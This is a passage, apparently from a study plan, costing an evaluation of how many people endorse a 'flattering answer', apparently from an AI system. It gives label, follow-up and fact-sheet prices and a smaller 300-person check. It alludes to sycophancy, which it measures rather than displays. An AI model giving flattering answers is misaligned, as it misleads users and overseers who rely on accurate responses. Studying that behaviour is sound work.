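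Cost ended the early validation of American election surveys. The full study here would cost about $76,000 plus the researchers' time, assuming $3 per label, $8 per follow-up and $20 per fact sheet. A developer would also have to remeasure the error rates after each major update. A smaller check, with 300 people who all get fact sheets, would cost about $8,400 for the follow-ups and fact sheets, and would estimate the share who endorse the flattering answer to within 6 percentage points.
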